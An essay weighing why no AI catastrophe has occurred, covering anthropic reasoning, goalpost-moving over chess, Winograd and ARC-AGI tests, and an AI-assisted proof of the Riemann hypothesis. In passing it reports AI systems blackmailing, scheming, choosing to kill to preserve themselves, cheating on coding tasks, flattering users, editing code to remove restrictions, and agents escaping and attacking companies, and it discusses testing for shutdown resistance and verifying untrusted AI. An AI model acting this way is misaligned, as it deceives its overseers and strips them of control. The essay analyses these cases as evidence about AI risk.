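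Suppose Jill, on Mars, has watched Earth through a telescope and would have been safe if Earth had been destroyed. She reasonably concludes from Earth's survival that the danger there is lower than it might have been. Jack, on Earth, knows everything that Jill knows. They differ only in that each knows which of the two they are, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes. So if Jill can learn from Earth's survival, Jack can too. In the example of the 200 worlds, a Martian looking at a world that had escaped would arrive at the same 17% as the people living on it.

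The factor of 5.5 is correct as arithmetic, but Thomas argues that it describes what survivors would see if the true chance were one in two. Survivors don't know the true chance and have to estimate it from the record. If they find one eruption in eleven periods, that record is about 72 times as likely if the true chance is one in eleven as it is if the true chance is one in two. Their chance of surviving that one eruption was 10% in either case, so it doesn't affect this comparison, and one in eleven remains the best estimate. The long survival makes a low risk more likely, but the deadliness of eruptions makes the record look too mild, and the two effects cancel out.

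*Against Anthropic Shadow* uses Russian roulette to argue that survival is evidence of safety. If you pick one of two guns, pull the trigger and survive, you should think it more likely that you picked the safer one, even though you could not have observed your own death. The post limits this argument to the case where only one world exists. If a vast number of worlds exist, some will contain survivors no matter how dangerous they all are, and people disagree about what a survivor should then conclude. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), which is about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, treats as unresolved whether the existence of life is evidence or should be assumed from the start.

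The replies are more convincing than the original argument, at least for ordinary questions about risk. Taking our existence for granted would also help neither side much, since our survival would then not be evidence that AI is safe or that it is dangerous. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the anthropic shadow argument, because they think the danger has not begun.

The short record is a more serious limit. Thomas discusses an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall based on our species' 200,000 years of existence. Surviving that long is a million times more likely if the natural extinction risk is about one in 100 million per year than if it is about one in 14,000. People have lived with ChatGPT and its successors for only four years. Even if those systems had carried a 20% chance of catastrophe every year, there would have been a 41% chance of avoiding one so far.

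### What would count against the view

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their theory of how training shapes an AI's motives unfalsifiable in practice. They argue that such a theory should predict something about the AIs that people can study now, and that if it makes predictions only about superintelligence, it resembles theology more than science. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models this capable and this easy to make friendly, and then said that their theory had been compatible with such models all along.

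The book's central claim would be proven false if somebody built a superintelligence with current methods and people were alive and well ten years later. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would survive to record the result, and they want governments to forbid the experiment. In *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the essay, a writer who is optimistic about alignment agrees that arguments for likely extinction are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support. The writer adds that this does not make the arguments wrong, but means that people's estimates depend heavily on their starting assumptions and on how far they trust theory.

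Optimists who expect AI to become very capable and stay friendly also predict no catastrophe this year, so a year without one is not evidence for either their view or Yudkowsky's over the other. Pessimists have predicted better than some other groups, such as people who thought general AI was a century away or that AI would remain a passive tool. But those successes do not justify more than 90% confidence in extinction, because many optimists also predicted powerful agents. To justify that much confidence, MIRI would need to have been right about something these optimists got wrong.

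Yudkowsky and Soares do accept some present-day behaviour as evidence. Their online material lists six cases:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed and wrote self-spreading programs.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had made up.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot on X, called itself MechaHitler.
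- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They think these cases are what one would expect if AIs have alien drives that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all recognisably human, and that most AIs, like most people, do not behave this way. One commenter on their essay called the argument about alienness a red herring, because an ordinary person who became superintelligent would probably be dangerous too. This seems right. The risk of catastrophe depends on whether an AI will override people to get what it wants, and an AI with humanlike drives could do that too.

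Anyone who counts such incidents as evidence for the view must also count their absence as evidence against it. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a pessimistic theory gave an 80% chance of an attack like the one on Hugging Face by December, and an optimistic theory gave 40%. Someone who considered the two theories equally likely should have raised the pessimistic theory's probability to 67% after the attack, or lowered it to 25% if the year had passed without one. A pessimist who would have dismissed a quiet year as the calm before the turn cannot also claim the attack as confirmation. Unless both sides wrote down their probabilities beforehand, each can say that the July attack was about what it expected.

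People can test at least one of MIRI's predictions before any catastrophe occurs. In 2025, MIRI argued that long, difficult tasks require a system to keep pursuing its objective when it meets obstacles, so AIs that are better at such tasks will also seem more driven by goals. The July agents behaved as MIRI predicted, although Barnett had also expected agency to grow. MIRI further argued that a capable, goal-driven AI will treat being shut down, or having its goal changed, as another obstacle. It compared such an AI to the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics when an opponent interferes but keeps playing to win.

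The evidence so far is mostly against this stronger prediction. The July agents were extremely persistent about their scores, but the investigators reported no resistance to shutdown. Companies could test the prediction much more directly by giving an agent a month-long project, telling it halfway through that they will replace its goal, and seeing whether it stalls, hides its work or tries to talk them out of it. If resistance grows as models learn to work for longer, MIRI will have been right about the mechanism well before anyone builds a superintelligence. If models that work for months still give up their goals when told to, MIRI would have to argue that resistance begins suddenly at some higher level, or that the models have learned to hide it.

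## The view that the goalposts were moved

Critics accuse people who warn about AI of moving the goalposts, which means changing a test after seeing the result to avoid the conclusion. They say these people named signs of danger and then, when the signs appeared and nothing terrible followed, named new ones. MIRI, for example, would face this accusation if it responded to a generation of obedient agents by saying that resistance begins at some higher level. Sceptics of AI face the same accusation, because they named tests of intelligence, such as winning at chess, and dropped them once machines passed.

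Whether the goalposts were moved affects whether we should count the feared abilities as having arrived. It cannot by itself explain why no catastrophe has happened, because changing a test does not prevent a disaster. If the old tests of intelligence were fair, intelligent machines have existed for years without a catastrophe, and anyone who thought intelligence alone would bring one was wrong. But sceptics were right to drop the tests if they were bad, and in that case the years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence that AI is safe.

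### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, and that any program that could would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, judged this prediction thoroughly disproved by IBM's Deep Blue. The program chose superb moves but could not have answered whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one.

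Davis was writing after a February 1996 match in which Deep Blue won the opening game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. A New York Times story, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, reported experts' reactions. "I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He now ranked music and literature above chess because they required a soul. The philosopher John Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. Herbert Simon, who in 1957 had predicted a computer champion within ten years, believed Deep Blue was thinking because it could recognise and discard useless moves. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested the board game Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit.

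Scientific American credits Hofstadter with the view that, to keep humanity special, people downgrade each ability that machines acquire. His own treatment of chess fits that description, but it is also how a reasonable person behaves when a clear prediction fails. He admitted the failure more than a year before Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997. The claim he replaced it with was worse, though, because nobody can check whether a composer has a soul.

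Kasparov wrote in The New York Review of Books that many AI researchers were also disappointed, because they had hoped for a machine with human creativity and intuition and got one that examined 200 million moves a second. They had valued chess as a test because they expected to learn something about thought from a machine that could win.

### Pronouns

Davis then helped design the next test. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, proposed asking machines what a word such as "it" refers to in pairs of sentences that differ only slightly. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Because the two versions are nearly identical, counting which words tend to occur together should not help. The machine would apparently have to know something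 about putting objects into containers.

Alexander remembers AI scientists promising that no machine could pass without true understanding, but the paper's claims were more careful. The strongest was that anything that passed would very probably be thinking as people do. Levesque and colleagues defended only a weaker claim, that it would be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people. They expected success to come from programs with explicit commonsense knowledge. If statistical methods worked better, "so be it", they wrote, but they also thought a system that used statistics alone would violate the spirit of the test. A reader could therefore have found support in the paper for either accepting or rejecting a pass.

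In 2016 no program did much better than guessing on the Winograd Schema Challenge. By May 2019 one scored 72.5%, and by November another scored 90.1%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) conceded that passing the test does not show commonsense reasoning, let alone intelligence. Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who both co-wrote the paper, were two of the three people who had proposed the test in 2012.

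Researchers had raised the objection before any system passed the test. In February 2011, Hofstadter emailed Davis to predict that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one narrow problem without getting any closer to understanding. Another researcher asked in 2012 whether a pass would convince the designers that a machine was intelligent. A third guessed that a smart graduate student with enough resources could solve the problem, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

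Hofstadter was only partly right. Although the test was a poor measure of intelligence, success at it was a fairly good sign of an important advance. The winning systems were language models trained on huge amounts of general text and then adapted to the test, and models of that kind went on to do far more than work out what pronouns refer to. Etzioni still listed such tests among his warning signs in 2020, after machines had reached 90%.

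### Alexander's three explanations

In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, Alexander lists many more tests that people dropped. When Alexander studied philosophy in about 2004, a popular view was that a computer was probably conscious if it said so without being programmed to. Language models did this constantly before companies trained them not to, and people laughed it off. Alexander offers three explanations for the pattern and accepts all of them.

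Perhaps intelligence is easier to mimic than anyone expected. This fits ELIZA, which fooled people with a few simple rules. We can check for mimicry by changing the task, because a trick that works on one kind of question usually fails on another. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, would have failed this test at once. Current models are harder to dismiss this way because they do well on many kinds of question. But their uneven results on paid work show that the objection still partly applies.

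Pride is another possible reason for moving the goalposts. MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* quotes a New York Times editorial, published the day before Deep Blue's final game, which suggested that creativity, intuition or even the ability to feel intimidated might set people apart. The editorial admitted that nobody knew whether these qualities would always be beyond machines, "but it is nice to think that they are." Pride is a poor argument against any particular revision, though, because people can have good reasons for a conclusion they want to be true.

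Alexander's third explanation, which seems likeliest to Alexander, is that intelligence always looks mechanical up close. Once we understand how a machine does something, we see only search, statistics or pattern matching. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had made the same argument in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), within days of Kasparov's defeat. McDermott wrote that any real explanation of intelligence must build it from parts that are not themselves intelligent, and that presumably no single operation in a brain cell is intelligent either. Hofstadter had said that a program can play chess without deep thought, just as one can fly without flapping wings. McDermott drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, because an aeroplane really does fly.

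If McDermott is right, "it's only statistics" is never a good reason to dismiss a machine's success on a test. But he still thought Deep Blue was barely intelligent, because it could do only one thing. A critic can therefore reject a test as too narrow, regardless of how the machine passed it.

### Whether people stopped being frightened

Alexander extended this reasoning to danger and predicted that no behavior will seem frightening once a real AI does it. He imagined a time when everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet and hide this from their programmers. In this scenario, people treat the problem as a job for the cybersecurity department and put up with it much as they put up with Excel turning entries into dates.

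The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came fairly close to that picture, and people reacted more strongly than Alexander expected. OpenAI paused some of its training, and the heads of rival companies called for a slower pace. But OpenAI released a more capable model less than two months after the attack.

Alexander writes that "everyone" once said an AI that edited its own code to remove restrictions would be a sign of the end, but names nobody who said it. Serious authors mostly described such abilities as parts of a larger danger. The accusation that people who warn about AI moved the goalposts by staying calm about Sakana's system applies only to those who had made the prediction. Barnett's complaint that pessimists can always disown a well-behaved AI is stronger, because it concerns a particular argument.

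### "Genuine creativity" and "AGI"

In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) complained that the goalposts had never moved as frantically as they did in November 2026. Less than a week after news of the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told him at a party that AI lacked genuine creativity because no AI had posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström joked that once AI has begun to enclose the Sun in solar collectors, he will be told that this is trivial engineering and that real intelligence would have colonised the galaxy.

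Häggström's more serious objection was that no AI could have met the standard yet, however creative it was. Mathematicians take years to decide that a question is one of the great ones, and AI had been capable of independent research in mathematics for less than a year. One remark at a party is weak evidence of what sceptics in general believe, but his reply would apply to anyone who used the same standard.

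Some apparent goalpost moving is a disagreement about words. Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, compares "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a cloud, which works as a landmark from far away but not from inside. In the early 2000s the term usefully distinguished imagined general systems from the spam filters of the day. By 2026 AI had met some people's definitions and was far from meeting others', so serious people could say that AGI had arrived in 2025 or that it was ten years off. Neither side may have changed its definition.

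The vagueness matters in practice because Microsoft's special access to OpenAI's technology depends partly on when OpenAI reaches AGI. Scientific American reports that since October 2025 an independent panel must verify any announcement that OpenAI has done so. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves the panel a lot of room for disagreement.

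Toner would rather people named the change they expect to matter, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. A LessWrong post linking to *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* adds that specific terms make it easier to prove a theory wrong. Specific terms would also make it easier to see who had changed their mind.

### A test for fair revision

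*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay from the spring of 2026, uses an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to distinguish fair revisions by critics of AI from evasions. It compares a critic who revises fairly to a climber who reaches what looked like the top and sees a higher peak behind it. The essay's author is apparently Joshua August "Gus" Skorburg, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada who publishes essays on AI.

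Astronomers who believed that everything circles the Earth kept adding small circles, called epicycles, to explain how the planets moved. The additions fitted past observations but predicted nothing new. Later astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. They saved the theory by proposing an unseen planet, calculated where it must be, and found Neptune there. Both groups revised their theories to deal with awkward facts, but the Newtonians' revision could have failed, because astronomers might have found no planet there.

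For AI, the essay counts a revision as fair if it gives a positive account of what intelligence, friendship or creativity involves and uses that account to make new predictions. A revision is unfair if it only protects the conclusion that AI lacks the quality. According to *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025), Lakatos also required a good replacement to have "more corroborated empirical content than the original", which means some of the new predictions must come true.

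The essay's main example is ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, and built puzzles that ordinary people find easy but nobody can solve by recalling facts. Most of the scores below come from a statement by Chollet that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced, the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), and ARC Prize's *Results*.

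| Version | What it tests | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Working out a puzzle's rule from a few examples | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Interpreting symbols and combining rules | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Exploring an unfamiliar game, working out its aim and planning | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, spring 2026) | 99.95% (GPT-6, September 2026) |

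When OpenAI's o3 passed the original version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, Chollet called the result surprising and wrote that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. Chollet and colleagues have also said in advance that they will end the series and accept that AGI has arrived when nobody can create new tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

Since the essay appeared, scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in the series, have risen from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 to 99.95% for GPT-6 about eight weeks later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one of the organisation's predictions failed. It had expected that AI might solve the games but would need many more moves than people. GPT-6 needed fewer moves than the typical person, in a sample of about 500 members of the public, on 96% of levels.

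ARC Prize could have discounted Astra's high score on its test, but did not. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, and 99.9% with software that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning. ARC Prize had said that a true AGI should manage with the standard version, but it reported both scores and wrote that Astra "clears this bar". It does not call Astra an AGI, and it had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It is now considering tests of self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

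The essay was right to call this fair conduct. It is less clear whether the series meets Lakatos's stricter requirement. The best evidence that it does is that GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and under 8% on ARC-AGI-3, which shows that the new version measured something the old one had missed. But the designers look for tasks that are hard for AI, which partly explains the low initial scores. ARC Prize (2025) also takes credit for having "pinpointed the arrival" of reasoning models, but that means it noticed the change promptly, not that it predicted it. Each gap the series has found has closed faster than the one before.

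### Four revisions

The same test can be applied to four common revisions. Two are explanations of why an ability turned out to matter less than expected, and two are claims about what a system still has to do. It helps to ask first whether anyone proposed the revision before machines passed the old test, since it is easy to fit an explanation to a known result. A late revision can still be fair. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI* (2025) appeared a month after o3's success, but it proposed a standard that machines could pass or fail. It would rate a system by how efficiently it reaches many goals in many different worlds, never using the same world twice.

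The claim that language was never the hard part misstates the history. Hofstadter said in advance that one kind of pronoun puzzle was not the crux, but most of the field said the opposite about language as a whole. The Jargon File and Bostrom both treated it as close to the entire problem, and Bensinger admits to being surprised. A fair correction is the weaker claim that language needed less general intelligence than people thought. This implies that fluent models should be bad at much else, which was true of freelance work in October 2025 but much less true 13 months later. Supporters of the weaker claim have not said what the models should still be unable to do in 2028, so it has few predictions left to test.

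The argument that agency is the missing piece holds up best. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about machines with lasting goals years before ChatGPT. In early 2024, when agents could do very little, Barnett's critic named agency skills as the main remaining gap. The critic predicted that serious trouble would come as those skills grew, and in July 2026 it did, although earlier in their development than he had feared. The argument succeeds only partly, because Barnett also expected agency to grow and no agent has been reported resisting shutdown.

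ARC-AGI-3 is another reason to be cautious about this revision. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described the benchmark's games as making the same demands on agents as real tasks. Models have since mastered the games but still fail at most freelance projects, so either the games leave out much of agency or paid work also requires something besides agency. Anyone who now says that "real" agency is what's missing should specify what a system with it could do.

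**"The thresholds needed rewording."** OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework before any of its models had reached the "high" level, and Anthropic narrowed a security requirement about a week before it had to meet it. Both changes came before the old test was failed or passed, but the companies deserve no credit for that timing. Revising a promise just before it falls due spares someone the burden of keeping it, without the risk involved in revising a prediction early. Neither company added a new prediction that could fail, so both changes are unsound by Lakatos's standard. They may still have been sensible policy, since a company can have good reasons to replace a badly written rule. To convince outsiders of this, a company could keep reporting how its models measure up to the old threshold, as ARC Prize does by publishing every new model's scores on the versions of its benchmark that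 it has replaced.

**"It is not real creativity."** People were already using creativity as a fallback objection by 1997, but the version Häggström heard was new. It came after the Riemann proof, and no machine could meet it for years, which makes it the clearest case of goalpost moving among the four. There are better versions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), published five months before the proof, quotes the question of whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. Researchers could try this by training a model on nothing written after that time, and sceptics would have to accept the answer. Epoch AI has already run a smaller test of the same kind, and neither of the two models tested came close to matching a training method that people had recently invented. A sceptic about AI's creativity can still make a respectable case if it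 rests on results like that one and the sceptic says beforehand what score would be high enough.

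## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a test of these views

The proof that Häggström's colleague dismissed is the best single case for comparing these views, because Yudkowsky had called the ability dangerous before it arrived, the date it arrived is known, and other people confirmed within a day that the proof was correct.

The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at points on a single line, apart from some points that are easy to find. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), this sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 and put off looking for a proof "after some fleeting vain attempts", a phrase Aaronson (2026) quotes at the start of *The stochastic parrots have apparently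 proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

### The machine that takes the solar system

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook credits Minsky with a version of the parable in which a program built to solve the hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to make more powerful supercomputers. Yudkowsky's 2001 version extended this to the whole solar system.

LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* sorts variants of the story by what went wrong. In a "subgoal stomp", the AI comes to value a means, such as computing power, as an end in itself. In a "Devil's Contract", it grants a wish literally and ruins the person who made it. Bostrom's 2014 version is closer to a third kind of mistake, which he called infrastructure profusion. The AI's only goal is to find the answer, but nobody has limited what it may use, so it turns the solar system, including the people who asked, into "computronium",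 matter arranged for computing.

Any sufficiently hard problem could replace the theorem in all these versions. The machine in the story seizes the solar system because it has not yet found a proof, and a machine that could find one with the computers it already had would have less reason to take more. The machine in the story also has enough power to dismantle planets. Claude had no such power, so the lack of a catastrophe in its case tells us very little about Bostrom's argument.

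### When the proof became a warning sign

Yudkowsky wrote in November 2026 that people had named the hypothesis as a canary "over the last three decades", but the dated warnings that he and others cite are much more recent. Snider links to a December 2024 post in which, by Snider's account, Yudkowsky named solving the hypothesis as a dangerous threshold. In the same year, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems.

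Häggström (2026) quotes Sutherland in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* Häggström had also meant to include a 2019 blog post by Alexander, but found on rereading it that it was about a different problem, P versus NP.

There is some evidence of an older and looser expectation. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years earlier even his most conservative colleagues in computer science would have agreed that it would be time to panic once AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved the Millennium Problems. These are mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, and they include the Riemann hypothesis. This is a recollection of sceptics' views, which they gave to explain why nobody needed to worry yet.

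Two years of warning is still enough for a fair test. But "dangerous threshold" could mean either that the AI that finds the proof is dangerous or that danger will soon follow. Yudkowsky took the second position after the proof, so his claim should be judged as one about a warning sign.

### How the proof came about

Claude had already tried once to prove the hypothesis and failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member told an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at it. The attempt did raise the known minimum for the share of zeros that lie on the critical line. Two days later, Scientific American ran an article by Joseph Howlett headlined *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*.

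Progress was quick after that. On 6 October, OpenAI released many mathematical results, including one on a weaker version of the hypothesis. Aaronson mentions that AI had by then proved that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the line. Mathematicians had long known that the distance is less than 1/2, and the hypothesis says that the zeros are exactly on the line. Alpöge's timeline starts with another OpenAI result from the same day and ends on 16 November, just under six weeks later.

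In the letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge says the proof derives from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov worked on a counterpart of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. His argument depends on multiplicity, the number of times a zero is repeated at the same point. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, but they can't differentiate a whole number, so the new proof imitates it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum over numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would have a thousand links. Alpöge expected that line alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

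Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right place to apply them. Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The ability that arrived in November was therefore that of an expert and an unreleased model working together. Nobody has shown that either could have done it alone, and the failed attempt in August doesn't settle the question because it came before the October results.

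Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have been close to a proof, without using AI. Masullo has a rival draft of more than 900 pages, but says it has problems and is far from ready. If the draft works out, the AI proof will be a slightly weaker sign that AI has gone beyond what people can do.

### How people checked it

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Nobody could read it all, but the computer check made that unnecessary.

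In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language's main library of mathematics, certified the proof the day after its release. They had four things to establish:

- The library's statement of the hypothesis is the one mathematicians mean. Experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
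- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared them.
- The reasoning is valid. Several checkers, by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The communities did not need to trust Claude or Alpöge. Two of the checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy, so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

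Sutherland, who had not wanted to meet the proof's author, was one of the first to check it. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Mathematicians know that the theorem is true, but they will need months to understand why the proof works. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with the help of AI systems from three companies, but it still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. A shortened version of the Lean proof appeared on 25 November.

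### How badly people forecast it

A week before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus was that somebody would settle the hypothesis in 2035, down from the 2040s in July. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of the year. Claude did no better, putting the chance at 0.05% for a 40-day window and calling anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so informed forecasters probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

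The mathematician Daniel Litt had considered whether an AI proof was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He expected the obstacles, such as long-term planning and consistency, to be the same ones that keep AI from doing many other jobs, and he allowed that researchers might soon overcome them.

These errors matter to the argument about danger. The milestone had an exact definition, a prize and a public forecasting question, and in August there was news of AI progress on a related problem. Even so, a few days before it happened, most people still thought it was many years off. There is no exact definition of a dangerous level of ability, so it would be optimistic to expect better warning of that, although mathematics may be unusual in how suddenly a long effort turns into a result.

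### Yudkowsky's uranium

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for seeing the proof as a bad sign. One is that people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis beforehand. The famous problems AI solved earlier may just have been the ones that happened to be easy for AI, but that explanation is less convincing here.

Yudkowsky also thinks the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which unfortunately includes making better AI. He compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the material is not yet deadly. But natural uranium contains less than 1% of the useful isotope, and most of the enrichment work is done by 15%.

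Häggström agrees, and says the result frightens him less for his profession than for how little time may be left. He argues that AI research has much in common with mathematics, and expects AI to be capable of starting runaway self-improvement within months. Soares had a good reply to the suggestion that the problem was perhaps just easier than expected. He said that finding radically more efficient AI methods might then be easier than expected too. In an interview with Epoch AI, Litt gives another reason to be wary of the suggestion. He says people often judge how hard a problem was by looking at the finished proof, which makes it easy to change the standard for success after a model has met it.

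The uranium comparison is weakest at its last step. Engineers know that the centrifuges that enrich uranium to 15% can also take it to 90%, but nobody knows whether the methods behind the proof will produce good AI research. Some of that research resembles mathematics because a computer can check the result, for example by measuring how fast a program trains, and models already do this part well. There is no comparably quick way to tell which idea deserves a month of expensive experiments, and in October two strong models did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method.

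Williams raises a broader version of this possibility, that the intelligence that settled the hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and code. AI would then solve the hardest theorems while struggling "to plan a wedding or produce a podcast". The other possibility Williams raises is that AI is terrifyingly close to superintelligence, and Williams says that nobody knows which is right. The results on freelance work give the first some support, but they are for released models, and Anthropic had not released the model that worked on the proof.

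### Snider's case for good news

Snider accepts that the proof means fast progress but denies that it makes disaster more likely. Pessimists have warned of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new fields while its good behaviour does not. Snider sees no such turn in Claude, which went from a pleasant but dim chatbot to a superhuman mathematician.

Snider also thinks people have been lucky that AI became a superhuman researcher before it had broad autonomy in the real world. Many developers hope AI will do the research that makes later AI safe. The usual objection is that an AI clever enough to do this research would be too dangerous to trust with it. Snider sees the proof as evidence that there is a period in which AI is clever enough and still trustworthy. A system that can work through 175,000 files of Lean might also be able to work through the billions of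 features inside a neural network.

Two readers objected. One, writing as Random Developer, doubted that there is anything for such a researcher to find. In Random Developer's view, the only alignment that exists is the weak kind we have now, which will fail the first time a superintelligence strongly wants it to, and an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would be a fantastic assistant for building stronger AI. Random Developer admitted this was an intuition, and said the proof would be very good news if alignment turns out to be solvable and companies slow down to work on it.

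The other reader, jonathanbreitg, asked what "broad real-world autonomy" meant and how research differed from it. This objection is more damaging, because Snider may have the order of events wrong. In September Yudkowsky and Soares, with Duncan Sabien, wrote that agents had broken loose inside OpenAI in May, were active across the internet in June, and were attacking other companies by July. These incidents came months before the proof. Snider could answer that those agents were reckless rather than broadly competent, but they were certainly acting in the real world.

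Much safety research can't yet be verified the way this proof was, which is a further difficulty for the hope of automating it. Mathematicians could accept 17 million lines from a machine because they had checkers that would have caught any error or trick. No such checker exists for an explanation of what a neural network's features do. A researcher would have to judge whether the explanation was true, which would give a deceptive AI room to mislead them. The proof is encouraging evidence that people can safely use a powerful AI they do not trust, so long as they can verify its work.

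### What each view should expect

No catastrophe occurred in the 15 days between the announcement and 5 December. One of Mowshowitz's headings reads "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You", which is plainly right for so short a period. Even if a system had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, there would be a 97% chance of getting through 15 days without one.

Almost every view led to the same expectation for those two weeks. They differ more about what kind of achievement the proof was and what should happen by the end of 2028. Few people wrote down their predictions, so the table lists what each explanation implies.

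| View | What it implied about the proof | What it must predict by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The abilities needed less general intelligence | AI could find the proof and still be bad at ordinary jobs | AI still fails at many ordinary jobs, especially where results are hard to check |
| People overestimated the danger | No serious harm | Stronger agents with wider access cause accidents and crime, but nothing close to a loss of control |
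| Agency and lasting goals were missing | No harm from a system that pursues only its assigned problem | Incidents grow worse as agents keep their goals from one job to the next |
| Self-improvement has not run away | No sudden jump in AI progress | With lasting bottlenecks, progress stays near its present pace; after a slow start, it keeps accelerating |
| Safeguards prevented the harm | Good behaviour under monitoring | Most serious trouble comes from systems with weak safeguards |
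| The dangerous level lies ahead | No catastrophe from this system | More capable agents become harder to correct, with no fixed date for disaster |
| People moved the goalposts | Some sceptics find reasons to discount the proof | The same people discount the next famous result |

The proof weakens the argument that AI has caused no catastrophe because it cannot stick at a long task. Litt listed planning and consistency among the obstacles, and Alpöge and Claude overcame both in a project that lasted weeks. The proof does not affect the part of the argument about lasting goals, since no one has reported that Claude had any goal beyond solving the problem.

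Yudkowsky's version of the warning is easier to test than most pessimistic claims, which is to its credit. If the methods generalise to building AI, progress should speed up well beyond the doubling that METR measured in October. If the pace is still about double at the end of 2028, the uranium comparison will have been wrong, even if people are alarmed by AI for other reasons. If Snider's optimism is right, AI should by then have produced some safety results that experts who did not build it accept as important.

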